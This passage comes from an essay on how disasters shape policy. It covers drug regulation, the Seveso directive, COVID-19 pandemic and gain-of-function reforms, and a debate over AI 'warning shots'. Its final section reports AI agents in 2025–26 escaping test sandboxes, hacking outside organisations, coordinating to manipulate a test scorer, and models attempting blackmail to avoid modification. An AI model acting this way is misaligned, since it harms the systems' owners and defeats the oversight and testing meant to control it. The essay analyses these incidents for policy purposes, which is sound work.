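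| Proposal | Main source | Bearing on thalidomide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must prove that a drug works | The hearings on prices and advertising | Hardly any, since thalidomide did work as a sedative | Passed |
| The FDA can control trials on patients | Concern about the thalidomide tablets | Direct | Passed |
| Companies cannot sell a drug just because the FDA has missed its deadline | A known weakness of the 1938 Act | Direct, since Kelsey had to keep restarting a 60-day clock | Passed |
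| Companies must license their patents | The hearings on prices | None | Dropped |

The economist Sam Peltzman doubted that Congress would have regulated claims of effectiveness without the thalidomide scandal (*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, 1973). But the birth defects were not evidence that other drugs were ineffective. By Birkland's test, which counts a reform as learning only if people took in something new, the effectiveness requirement reflects three years of testimony about the drug business. Congress learned from thalidomide that companies could hand out untested drugs with very little supervision. The proposal on patents, which had the least to do with thalidomide and threatened profits most directly, did not become law.

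The 1962 change was also smaller than it looks. According to a 1977 essay on the politics of drug regulation, republished by the Cato Institute, the FDA already weighed effectiveness before then. It had to, because it couldn't judge whether a drug's risks were acceptable without knowing its benefits.

### Seveso and the chemical plants of Europe

On 10 July 1976, a reactor overheated at a chemical plant near Seveso, north of Milan, and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. The cloud killed no one at the time, but it killed thousands of animals and gave about 200 people, mostly children, a severe skin disease. The company took more than a week to tell the authorities what was in the cloud, and the authorities began moving families out about two weeks after the release.

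The European Community's 1982 directive covered major industrial accidents in general, including fires and explosions, rather than only dioxin or plants that made the same product. Companies with large stocks of dangerous substances had to identify what could go wrong, show the authorities their precautions, prepare emergency plans and make sure people living nearby were informed.

Part of this breadth came from learning. Apart from the leak itself, the worst failure at Seveso was that nobody outside the company knew what they were dealing with, which could happen with any chemical. Officials could also compare Seveso with other European accidents, as the more successful students compared cases in the tumour experiments. An explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974, and one at Beek in the Netherlands killed 14 in 1975. The three plants made different things, so it was hard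 to blame one substance.

The directive also drew on work already in progress. Britain had appointed an expert committee on major hazards after Flixborough, and by 1976 it was proposing that companies notify the authorities of large stocks of dangerous substances. Differing safety rules could also give companies in lax countries an advantage, so the Community had a commercial reason to write one law for all of industry, regardless of what anyone had learned from the dioxin release.

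The later history is less encouraging. The duties were general from the start, but the list of places and substances they applied to grew largely in response to particular accidents:

| Accident | Later change to the directive |
|---|---|
| Bhopal, India, 1984: gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands | 1987: stricter limits for several very toxic substances |
| Basel, Switzerland, 1986: a warehouse fire polluted the Rhine | 1988: wider coverage of storage |
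| Baia Mare, Romania, 2000: cyanide escaped from a mining-waste pond | 2003: coverage of some mining waste |
| Enschede, the Netherlands, 2000: a fireworks store exploded | 2003: stricter treatment of fireworks and explosives |
| Toulouse, France, 2001: ammonium nitrate exploded | 2003: stricter treatment of ammonium nitrate |

Two general revisions fit this pattern less neatly. The 1996 version required companies to have a system for managing safety and governments to consider hazards when they allow building near a plant. The 2012 version adopted a new classification of chemicals and gave the public more information. Even so, warehouse fires were a risk before the one in Basel, and officials could have covered storage more fully in 1982. The law also leaves nuclear and most military dangers to other bodies, so it covers roughly only what other agencies do not.

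### What the Second World War taught about coordination

The Second World War was closer in size to a level 1 event than any of these accidents, so it is a more relevant test of Mindermann's hope that people will learn to coordinate in general from a catastrophe caused by failed coordination. The United Nations Charter, signed in June 1945, was broad. It set up the Security Council to deal with threats to peace, and the Economic and Social Council to work on health, living standards, education and human rights. The World Health Organization followed in 1948.

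Much of this was older than the war. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, had a health organisation and economic committees. In August 1939, days before Germany invaded Poland, a League committee under the Australian statesman Stanley Bruce proposed expanding this work under a new central body. Governments had also met to discuss quarantine in 1851, after outbreaks of cholera, and had founded a telegraph union in 1865. In both of these earlier cases, they learned to coordinate on a problem by dealing with that same problem, much as Beckstead would expect.

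Many of the founders of the United Nations came to believe from the experience of the 1930s that mass unemployment and trade barriers had helped to cause the war, so they treated economic cooperation as a way of keeping the peace. Article 55 of the Charter makes this connection explicit. The lesson extended to other fields, but it was still mainly about war, and it did not require anyone to believe that a war shows how badly states will handle an epidemic.

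Governments signed the UN Charter six weeks before the United States bombed Hiroshima, and it has no provisions on nuclear weapons. In January 1946 the General Assembly used its first resolution to create a commission on atomic energy. Although both had suffered through the worst war in history, the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other enough to agree on inspections or on who should give up what first, and the commission stopped work within four years.

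Smallpox is the better example for Mindermann. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide eradication campaign to the World Health Organization in 1958, the United States later strongly supported it, and by 1980 the disease was gone. Both governments wanted the same result, and neither had to disarm to get it. A general institution made this sort of cooperation easier, and it might not have existed in the same form without the war. But Bruce's report suggests that the League could have grown in the same direction in peacetime, so even smallpox is only modest evidence that a catastrophe was necessary.

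### The price of the 1962 law

Broad reforms cost money and can do harm in cases they were never meant for. The best-known estimate of such a drawback comes from Peltzman's study of the 1962 drug law. He counted drugs with a chemical formula that nobody had marketed before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To check whether the number of new drugs would have fallen anyway, Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop to the law. He estimated that consumers lost much more from useful drugs that never appeared than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug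 purchases.

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on this conclusion in the same journal. According to the essay republished by the Cato Institute, policy experts gave such studies an "exceedingly chilly" reception.

The size of the drop is uncertain. The model is based on 15 years of data, and introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Measured from 27, the later fall is about 40% rather than 61%. Peltzman's comparison with Britain is stronger evidence, because British patients had also taken thalidomide and any general alarm should have affected both countries. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, also found that regulation was a major cause of rising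 costs and risks in drug research, which had become more concentrated in large multinational companies.

The more serious doubts concern the benefits. Official reviewers later examined some 3,400 products that companies had introduced between 1938 and 1962 and judged about 1,000 of them ineffective, so the problem Kefauver described was real. Peltzman's article also leaves out drug safety, but this matters less than it seems to, because the 1938 law had already stopped thalidomide and it is unclear how many further disasters the 1962 law prevented.

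The drop also can't be attributed entirely to the law's breadth. Besides requiring proof that drugs worked, the law tightened control of trials and removed the FDA's deadline, and some of the delay must have come from the parts that dealt directly with the scandal. *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024) argues that myths about the FDA's role in the tragedy led to decades of obstruction of beneficial drugs. If this is right, much of the damage came from a mistaken account of a narrow event.

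Delay may do the most harm in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited*, which applies Peltzman's question to recent policy, finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. The requirement to prove effectiveness also works badly for some dangers. Doctors may not infect volunteers with smallpox to test a treatment, and no natural cases remain to study. In 2002 the FDA therefore began to accept animal studies as evidence that some treatments of this kind work. The general rule had needed an exception for the type of disease that worries people who study existential risk.

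Broad duties can also leave no particular body responsible for a risk. Between 2000 and 2001 Britain had severe floods, protests that blocked fuel supplies, and an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease in farm animals. These crises led to the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, which replaced civil defence law from 1948 with duties to assess and plan for emergencies of all kinds. The Act placed the main duties on local councils, emergency services and health bodies, but placed no equivalent duty on ministries. A council could plan for a flood on its own river but had little influence over the national supply of fuel or vaccines.

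### All-hazards planning as a middle course

All-hazards planning is meant to keep the benefits of a general reform without applying one rule to everything. Planners write a common core that covers who takes charge, how agencies communicate and how they call for help, then add an annex for each important hazard. The United States extended this kind of thinking to the largest dangers with its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022.

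The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, who studied disasters for several decades, divided the work in a disaster into tasks created by the hazard itself, such as filling sandbags or removing a poison, and tasks created by the response, such as finding out what has happened, moving staff and deciding which agency leads. He argued that the second kind is much the same in every disaster, so people can prepare for it once.

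Emergency management's most widely used tool began as a response to wildfires. In 1970, fires in southern California killed 16 people in 13 days, and fire services from different places struggled to work together because they had different terms, radios and chains of command. They developed a shared arrangement, the Incident Command System, in which each responder has one superior and everybody uses the same names for jobs. Other services gradually adopted it, but the federal government made it the national standard for emergencies of every kind only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, more than thirty years after the fires.

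In 2006, Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre reported that, in nine disasters involving federal search and rescue teams, the Incident Command System worked best among people who had trained together and already agreed on what needed doing. It worked less well for volunteers and for agencies whose staff had never met, which suggests that giving everyone the same chart of responsibilities does not replace practice.

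Nigeria's response to Ebola shows that capacity built for one disease can help against another. When a traveller brought the virus to Lagos in July 2014, officials put a manager from the national polio programme in charge and copied its emergency centre. Field workers made about 18,500 visits to check on nearly 900 people who might have caught the disease, and the outbreak ended with 20 cases and 8 deaths. The polio programme's staff, maps and habit of daily reporting were useful against Ebola, though its vaccine was not. Containment was also easier because people do not usually transmit Ebola before they have symptoms, which gives health workers time to find them.

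More than 260 people were injured in the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, but everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. Hospitals had rehearsed for various kinds of mass-casualty events. They were also lucky that medical tents stood near the finish line and several major trauma centres were close by. A smaller city with an equally good plan might have lost many of these patients.

GAO's finding that most federal emergency capabilities suit natural disasters as well as attacks was a judgement about what should be useful, not a record of what had been. Cases like those in Nigeria and Boston, together with the problems of scale, suggest a more cautious division:

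| Capacity | Where it carries over | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Command and communication | Most emergencies, among people who have practised together | Agencies that meet for the first time in the disaster, or a loss of power and telephones |
| Field health workers and laboratories | Other infectious diseases | Floods and explosions, except to prevent later outbreaks |
| Extra hospital capacity | Bombings, crashes and short epidemics | Emergencies that last for months and make the staff sick |
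| Evacuation and public shelters | Floods, fires and chemical leaks | Epidemics, when crowding spreads infection |
| Stored food and fuel | Any interruption of supply | Interruptions that outlast the store |
| Detection, vaccines and safety rules for a particular technology | Close relatives of the original danger | Nearly everything else |

Prevention is therefore left mostly to the annexes. A finance ministry can easily overlook this because one plan for everything looks like a saving. If the ministry funds the core plan but lets the annexes lapse, the country may face an outbreak with an excellent command centre but no test for the disease.

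All this evidence also comes from emergencies that left most of the world undamaged. Nigeria had foreign laboratories and advisers, and ambulances in Boston could take patients to hospitals. Without such help, as in a level 1 event, the value of the common core would depend much more on what each place had stored and could repair by itself. Few all-hazards exercises test that, since organisers usually assume help will arrive within days.

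## COVID-19: what was learned for worse pandemics and for other risks

In 2020 Michael Aird, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, put Beckstead's claim in a form that could be tested. He asked whether COVID-19 would lead societies to prepare only for more pandemics, or also for other unlikely dangers with very high stakes, such as those from AI. In March 2020 Ord told Axios that he thought humanity would rise to the challenges of the coming period and "get our house in order".

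COVID-19 is the largest recent test of whether people generalise from disasters, though it was much smaller than a level 1 event. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that there were about 15 million more deaths than usual in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2% of humanity. But every government faced the pandemic at the same time, so if people do generalise, there should be some sign of that by now, and the signs should be strongest for the dangers most like COVID-19.

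### Another natural pandemic

The clearest gain was in vaccines. Britain authorised the first fully tested one in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) contrasts this rapid innovation with the weaknesses that the pandemic exposed in global institutions.

Governments tried to fix some of those weaknesses with a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025. Manufacturers that take part would give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic, with at least half of that share free. The United States took no part in the final talks and left WHO in January 2026.

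No country can sign or ratify the agreement until an annex is finished, according to a WHO explanation reprinted in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. The 20% also depends on this annex, under which countries would quickly hand over samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive a share of the resulting products. In the spring of 2026 negotiators asked for up to another year. That November, members were still negotiating and aimed to finish by May 2027, more than seven years after the first cases, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

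The delay comes from conflicting interests among countries. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want anonymous access to the sequences. A country that shared a new virus could not then tell which company had used it, and would have no guarantee of getting the vaccine. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for Third World Network, a group that speaks for developing countries, reports that in September delegates had still not settled which pathogens the system should cover. The draft definition depends on whether a pathogen could keep spreading among people and cause a pandemic emergency. It does not mention the pathogen's origin, so it would include an engineered one.

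This dispute began before COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members agreed on a sharing scheme in 2011, but it covered only influenza viruses with pandemic potential, since influenza had caused the dispute, and so it did not apply to coronaviruses. The annex would extend the principle to other pathogens, but it took a second and far larger disaster to make governments attempt this.

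Raising money for preparedness has been harder than agreeing on principles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk* compares the pandemic's cost to the United States, more than $16 trillion, with the $65 billion that the White House thought it needed for preparedness. On these figures, the spending would pay for itself if it cut the cost of one similar pandemic by about 0.4%. If there were only a 10% chance of such a pandemic while the equipment and staff were still in place, the cut would need to be about 4%. Congress still dropped a proposed $30 billion for preparedness from the Biden administration's main spending bill. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against new diseases, asked donors for $3.5 billion in 2022 and received pledges of about $1.5 billion.

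In 2025 the American government went further and cut work already under way. It cancelled awards worth up to $766 million for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, then began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the first type ready in 2020. Ord's explanation, that people stop paying for defences once the sting of the last error fades, does not fit this very well. COVID-19 had not been forgotten, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had drawn a lesson from it that was nearly the opposite of Ord's. He said that mRNA vaccines protected people poorly against infections like COVID-19, a judgement that most vaccine researchers reject.

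Britain did better at correcting its mistake of planning only for influenza. Officials now plan by route of transmission, including touch, blood and insect bites as well as air. In autumn 2025 they rehearsed a pandemic in a national exercise called Pegasus. The response generalised modestly, because the new plans cover diseases quite unlike COVID-19.

Even so, most of these measures would suit a pandemic about as bad as the last one. In 2020 power stations, farms and water plants kept running because their workers faced a fairly small risk of death. A virus that killed one in ten of those it infected could keep those workers at home long before any vaccine was ready. If the factories stopped too, the promised 20% of production would supply very little.

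### Viruses from laboratories

In gain-of-function research, scientists give an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of this work is harmless. The dispute is over experiments that make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful, which some scientists run to learn which changes to watch for in wild viruses. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) traces federal policy on these experiments back to a pause in 2014.

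| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | A pause in funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful |
| 2017 | An end to the pause, and review of the riskiest proposals by the whole department before funding |
| May 2024 | A single policy to replace earlier ones, due to take effect a year later |
| May 2025 | An executive order suspending funding for dangerous experiments and calling for a new policy within 120 days |
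| July 2026 | A ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research |

The 2014 pause came a few months after accidents at federal laboratories that killed nobody. Staff may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. After COVID-19, the government took more than six years to go further than it had in 2014. The policy came 441 days after the order instead of the intended 120, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear in the meantime which older rules still applied.

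The new rules are broad. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), no federal agency may fund an experiment that meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
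- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The agent must also be capable of serious harm to society, such as a surge of patients that hospitals cannot handle. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such work. Earlier policies had mostly relied on lists of pathogens, whereas this one applies to any agent that could do enough damage.

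An independent body must review any experiment that might meet the definition before an agency can fund it. This is close to the best reform considered for the imaginary laboratory escape, where a scientist with a stake in the work had judged its safety. Researchers still make the first assessment, but the body may audit up to a quarter of the cases where they decide the rules do not apply. Researchers who make a false declaration can lose federal funding for five years.

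Wain-Hobson, who supports the ban, notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven categories had already appeared in the Fink report of 2004, an American study of how biotechnology could go wrong. COVID-19 seems to have won new supporters for these old proposals, as the Exxon Valdez spill did for those in the Oil Pollution Act.

Scientists disagree about whether the rules will help. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control, fears that officials could apply them too loosely or too strictly, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist, thinks they are meant to scare people away from all research on infectious disease. What happened after the 2025 order partly supports her worry. The order drew on a lesson from COVID-19, but about half of the 40 projects that officials suspended concerned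 tuberculosis, a long-known bacterial disease that spreads slowly and that doctors can usually treat.

Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports a related objection, that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The evidence is mixed. GAO found that scientists had learned from the research how pathogens infect people and spread, but that there was no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. There was much wider agreement that the work could be dangerous.

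The larger weakness is that the ban covers only federal money. The policy only encourages laboratories without federal funding to adopt similar safeguards, and according to a footnote, stopping the work everywhere would take a new law. Scientists may still design a dangerous virus on a computer, unless the project involves a country, institution or person on an official list of concern. The ban also won't stop someone who plans to release a virus on purpose, because they won't be seeking federal funding.

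Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy covers natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks, so on paper it addresses more of this danger. The Council on Strategic Risks, an American research group quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, called the strategy an important step but wanted sustained attention to implementing it.

### What the dispute over the origin did to the lesson

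Nobody has established where COVID-19 came from, and each possible origin suggests a different reform. In June 2025 WHO's scientific advisers judged that the available evidence favoured a jump from animals. They could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not shared the data they asked for. The CIA had said in January that a laboratory origin was more likely, but with low confidence.

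| Possible origin | Reform that addresses it most directly | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| An infected animal at a market or farm | Limits on the wildlife trade and testing of animals | China banned eating wild land animals in February 2020; the Pandemic Agreement covers prevention but is not in force |
| A natural virus that infected a researcher | Safety rules for fieldwork and all laboratory samples | NIH proposed wider biosafety rules in August 2026 |
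| A virus that scientists had altered | Limits on the experiments | The American funding ban of July 2026 |

People often merge the last two possibilities into a single "lab leak". But if a researcher caught an unaltered bat virus, a ban on altering viruses would not have prevented the pandemic. The draft rules from NIH (2026) would be more relevant, because they extend biosafety requirements from genetically modified material to all biohazards. They have had far less publicity than the ban.

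The US reform that went furthest matches the most dramatic of the three stories. The same policy stops federal funding for biological research in countries of concern, and American money had supported coronavirus research in Wuhan before the pandemic. Stone's account of causal stories explains why this version was so useful to politicians. Voters can blame someone for a virus that escaped from a funded laboratory more easily than for one that jumped from an animal, which is close to an accident of nature.

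The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 should have mattered much less than it did. An influenza strain that had vanished in the 1950s returned in 1977 almost unchanged, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If they are right, research has caused one or two pandemics in the 77 years since 1950, depending on the origin of COVID-19. That is a rate of 1.3% or 2.6% a year, or about 1.9% for someone who thinks the two origins equally likely. Two events are far too few to establish a rate, but the origin of COVID-19 changes the estimate only by a factor of two, and few sensible laboratory rules would be worth having at 2.6% but not at 1.3%.

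Lipsitch had argued for caution before COVID-19. In 2014 he and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of work on virulent, transmissible influenza in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, which implies a total risk of 1% to about 10% for ten laboratories working for ten years. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the best-known experiments, thought the figures were much too high for a laboratory like his. They could have continued this argument in the same terms after the pandemic, but by then anyone who proposed stricter rules seemed to be taking sides on what had happened in Wuhan. This gave scientists who believed in an animal origin a reason to resist rules they might otherwise have accepted.

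### Disasters without a pathogen

The best candidate for a lesson that spread beyond disease is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which U.S. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced in June 2022. The bill defines these threats to include human extinction, and its examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and new technologies. Breaking Defense wrote at the time that the American government had never made a single assessment of such risks.

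The bill's link to COVID-19 is weaker than its timing suggests. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, Peters defended it in general terms, as preparation for unlikely events that are hard to foresee, such as supervolcanoes and solar flares. Supporters outside Congress made the connection explicitly. The Federation of American Scientists argued that global risks from pandemics to climate change had caught the government unprepared, and used the cost of COVID-19 to show that preparation was cheap. The pandemic probably made senators more willing to listen, but a small group of specialists had worried about these risks for years and would have wanted such a bill anyway.

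The original bill, as summarised in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), required the president to set up an interagency committee. Congress passed a revised version in December 2022 as part of the annual defence law. This version required the homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA to report on the risks within a year and every ten years afterwards, add to federal emergency plans a strategy for keeping civilians alive, and test that strategy in an exercise. RAND, a research organisation, published the assessment in October 2024, about ten months late. It covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

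The duties that followed were to study, plan and rehearse. The Act did not fund a grain reserve, backup for the power grid or research into feeding people after a volcanic winter. In March 2025 President Trump ordered that responsibility for preparedness shift towards states and local governments, which are poorly placed to deal with any of RAND's six hazards.

In Britain, a House of Lords committee explicitly used COVID-19 as evidence that the country planned badly for severe events of many kinds. Its December 2021 report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, called for a government chief risk officer. Ministers instead appointed a head of resilience, a less independent post. They also lengthened the period over which officials judge the likelihood of accidents and natural disasters from two years to five. Although the UK Covid-19 Inquiry was about a single disease, it later recommended a new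 independent body to advise on emergencies in general.

In his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the pandemic to argue for better preparation for "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks". He proposed an emergency platform that would bring governments, companies and agencies together during any global shock. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, governments asked him to work on ways of responding to such shocks but neither created nor funded a standing body.

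### How far the lesson spread

Aird's question has a different answer for each danger, and for each of the three things a disaster might change.

| Danger | Did concern spread? | Did reform follow? | Would it reduce the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another natural pandemic | Yes, almost everywhere | In part: faster vaccines and better plans, but an unsigned treaty and American cuts | Somewhat, if the pandemic is no worse than COVID-19 |
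| A pandemic from a laboratory | Yes, largely among people who think it has already happened | Yes, in American funding rules | Somewhat for accidents, hardly at all for deliberate release |
| Nuclear war, eruptions, AI and other dangers | A little, among officials and specialists | Reports, plans and advice | Very little so far |

This mostly supports Beckstead. Official reports applied the lesson to quite different hazards, some of them explicitly, but funding and binding rules were limited to disease. It would be hard to name a reserve, a building or a team of any size that exists because of COVID-19 and is meant to protect people from nuclear war or a supervolcano.

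How closely the pandemic matched future dangers does not fully explain which reforms followed, though. The firmest rule concerns laboratories, which may have had nothing to do with the pandemic, rather than natural outbreaks, which will certainly recur. One reason is that a government can save money with a single decision to stop funding an experiment, but has to pay for surveillance and vaccine factories every year. The ban also had a visible target and a public looking for someone to blame. Reforms for natural pandemics had few opponents in principle, but they had to compete for money with other government spending.

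It is also too early for a final judgment. The United Nations took decades to show its value, and a plan for any global shock could matter a great deal in the next one. But the public's attention has already moved on, and most of the reforms it might have helped pass are still drafts.

### Soares's argument from gain-of-function research

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had reached a gloomier conclusion four years earlier in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022). He wrote that in early 2021 he had advised effective altruists to do all they could to improve government policy on biological risk, as practice for AI, and that they had achieved roughly nothing. He argued that if they could not get governments to agree to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that had killed millions of people and cost trillions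 of dollars, they had little hope of getting agreement on AI.

The argument depends on biology being an easier case than AI. Governments pay for much of the biological research, and Soares thought that only a handful of scientists wanted to do the dangerous part. AI companies expect enormous profits, and the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. He saw some merit in the reply that sympathetic advisers would be more senior by the next crisis, but doubted that good advisers make much difference. He wrote that anyone who expects a warning shot to make governments take the danger seriously has to explain why reasonable people would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

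Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, answered that a government can fail at an easier task and still succeed at a harder one, because governments are large and inconsistent and COVID-19 is a single case. He put the remaining hope at perhaps 10% and asked for cases in which governments had handled something harder, suggesting the Year 2000 computer bug and the ban on biological weapons. Other readers added the control of nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and ozone-depleting gases. Kaj Sotala recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had looked into such bans and found that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them.

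That finding makes the slow progress on gain-of-function research look worse, since few people wanted the experiments, and it makes AI look harder than anything on the list except perhaps nuclear weapons. Even with nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb and had the power to pressure them. Kokotajlo's logic is sound, but the examples show only that success is possible, which Soares had not denied.

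Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, thought that Soares had the wrong audience in mind. Hubinger hoped that a warning shot would change the behaviour of laboratories that already worried about AI risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Shah expected it to show that the risk was real, which would bring more people into safety research and make it easier to persuade companies to adopt particular techniques. This is the strongest of the replies, because a company can change course without a treaty or a vote. But the companies compete, so one that slows down alone may let a competitor take the lead, and preventing that is a job for governments.

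Thomas Larsen estimated the probability of a version of this route. He put the chance of a warning shot at less than 10%, the chance that it would then move enough people and money towards safety at 80%, and the chance that this shift would be sufficient at 70%, for a combined chance of less than 5.6%. Oliver Habryka doubted the 80% estimate enough to offer to bet against it.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made a different estimate. He assumed a world that would end in disaster without any warning shots, and asked how likely they were to save it:

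| Step | Lifland's guess in 2022 |
|---|---|
| At least one warning shot happens | 75% |
| People concerned about AI risk have a good plan for reacting to it | 50% |
| They have enough influence to carry out the plan | 35% |
| The plan turns disaster into a good future | 5% |

The product is 0.66%, which he thought high for a single way of reducing the risk. He described the numbers as very rough and the last one as a gut-level guess, so they are a better guide to where he saw the difficulty than to what will happen. His 75% is much higher than Larsen's 10% partly because he used the term loosely. He argued that the event need not resemble the danger people fear most, provided it frightens them about AI and somebody has a plan ready.

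The American ban on gain-of-function funding is fairly good evidence that a disaster need not closely match a future danger to bring relevant reform. COVID-19 may not have come from a laboratory, but enough people believed that it had, a list of dangerous experiments had existed since 2004, and officials eventually turned the list into a rule. However, when the match is loose, frightened people may restrict the wrong things, as the suspended tuberculosis projects show.

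The ban also weakens Soares's evidence without overturning his argument. "Nothing" is no longer accurate, since a government did act, but it acted alone, only on its own spending, and after six and a half years. If a warning shot about AI led to reform at that pace, the systems the reform was meant to control might by then be several generations out of date.

In Lifland's table, guaranteeing that a good plan was ready would double his estimate to 1.3%. Also guaranteeing enough influence to carry it out would raise the estimate to 3.75%. The rest depends on whether any plan would work, and he was far less confident of that than of the world getting a warning.

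## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, and the lessons governments drew

By the end of 2026, governments had seen alarming incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long computer tasks without a person directing each step) broke out of tests and into other organisations' computers. Nobody died and the damage was small. But these incidents resemble a loss of control over AI much more closely than COVID-19 does, so they help to show whether a close resemblance to a future danger brings reform when the harm is slight.

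### The incidents

Most of the incidents of 2025 involved chatbots and laboratory tests. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists several. Chatbots sustained delusions in vulnerable users, some of whom became suicidal. One model called itself MechaHitler. In contrived tests, other models tried blackmail to avoid being modified. The essay describes the world's response as "a collective shrug". In November 2025 Anthropic reported an incident closer to ordinary crime, in which people had used its Claude Code tool to carry out most of a hacking operation.

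In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into computer systems without anyone asking them to, during internal cybersecurity tests run with some safeguards reduced. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and data. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), which summarises the investigations, reports that OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model.

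METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. About 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that they were cooperating to manipulate the system that scored the test. It also warned that the records were vast and incomplete, and that AI agents had helped examine them.

Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told a conference in Helsinki that the agents had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The company's security team had first noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy.

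Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar cases. At the end of July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* notes that AI companies often revealed such breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The public cannot learn from a breakout while a company keeps it secret, just as it could not learn from Arkhipov's refusal while that was secret.

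### Warning signs, in the strict vocabulary

The Hugging Face attack was a warning sign rather than a warning shot, because it was not a catastrophe and nobody can yet show that it reduced any risk. It was probably also a near miss, since agents that could break into one company might have done serious damage at another.

Many people call the attack a warning shot anyway, in the looser of the two senses given in AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* A post on the EA Forum, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, expresses hope that the attack might be the jolt that politicians and the public need, but also complains that society is mostly not waking up.

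The attack matches the danger of uncontrolled AI very well on three of the four dimensions of fit, but it was far less severe. The hazard was an AI system acting against its developer's wishes, the mechanism was the system using means that people had not approved to pursue a goal they had set, and the institution that failed was a leading AI company.

*Will there be warning shots?* argues that the gap in severity is to be expected. A superintelligence capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people time to shut it down, so any AI disaster that humanity survives will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People can then say that the lesson applies only to weak systems. If this is right, early AI incidents will always look unlike the worst case, even when the underlying fault is the same.

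### The responses, from narrow to broad

The table sorts the responses roughly by how much danger beyond the original incident each would cover.

| Response | Older than the attack? | Who linked it to the incidents? | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
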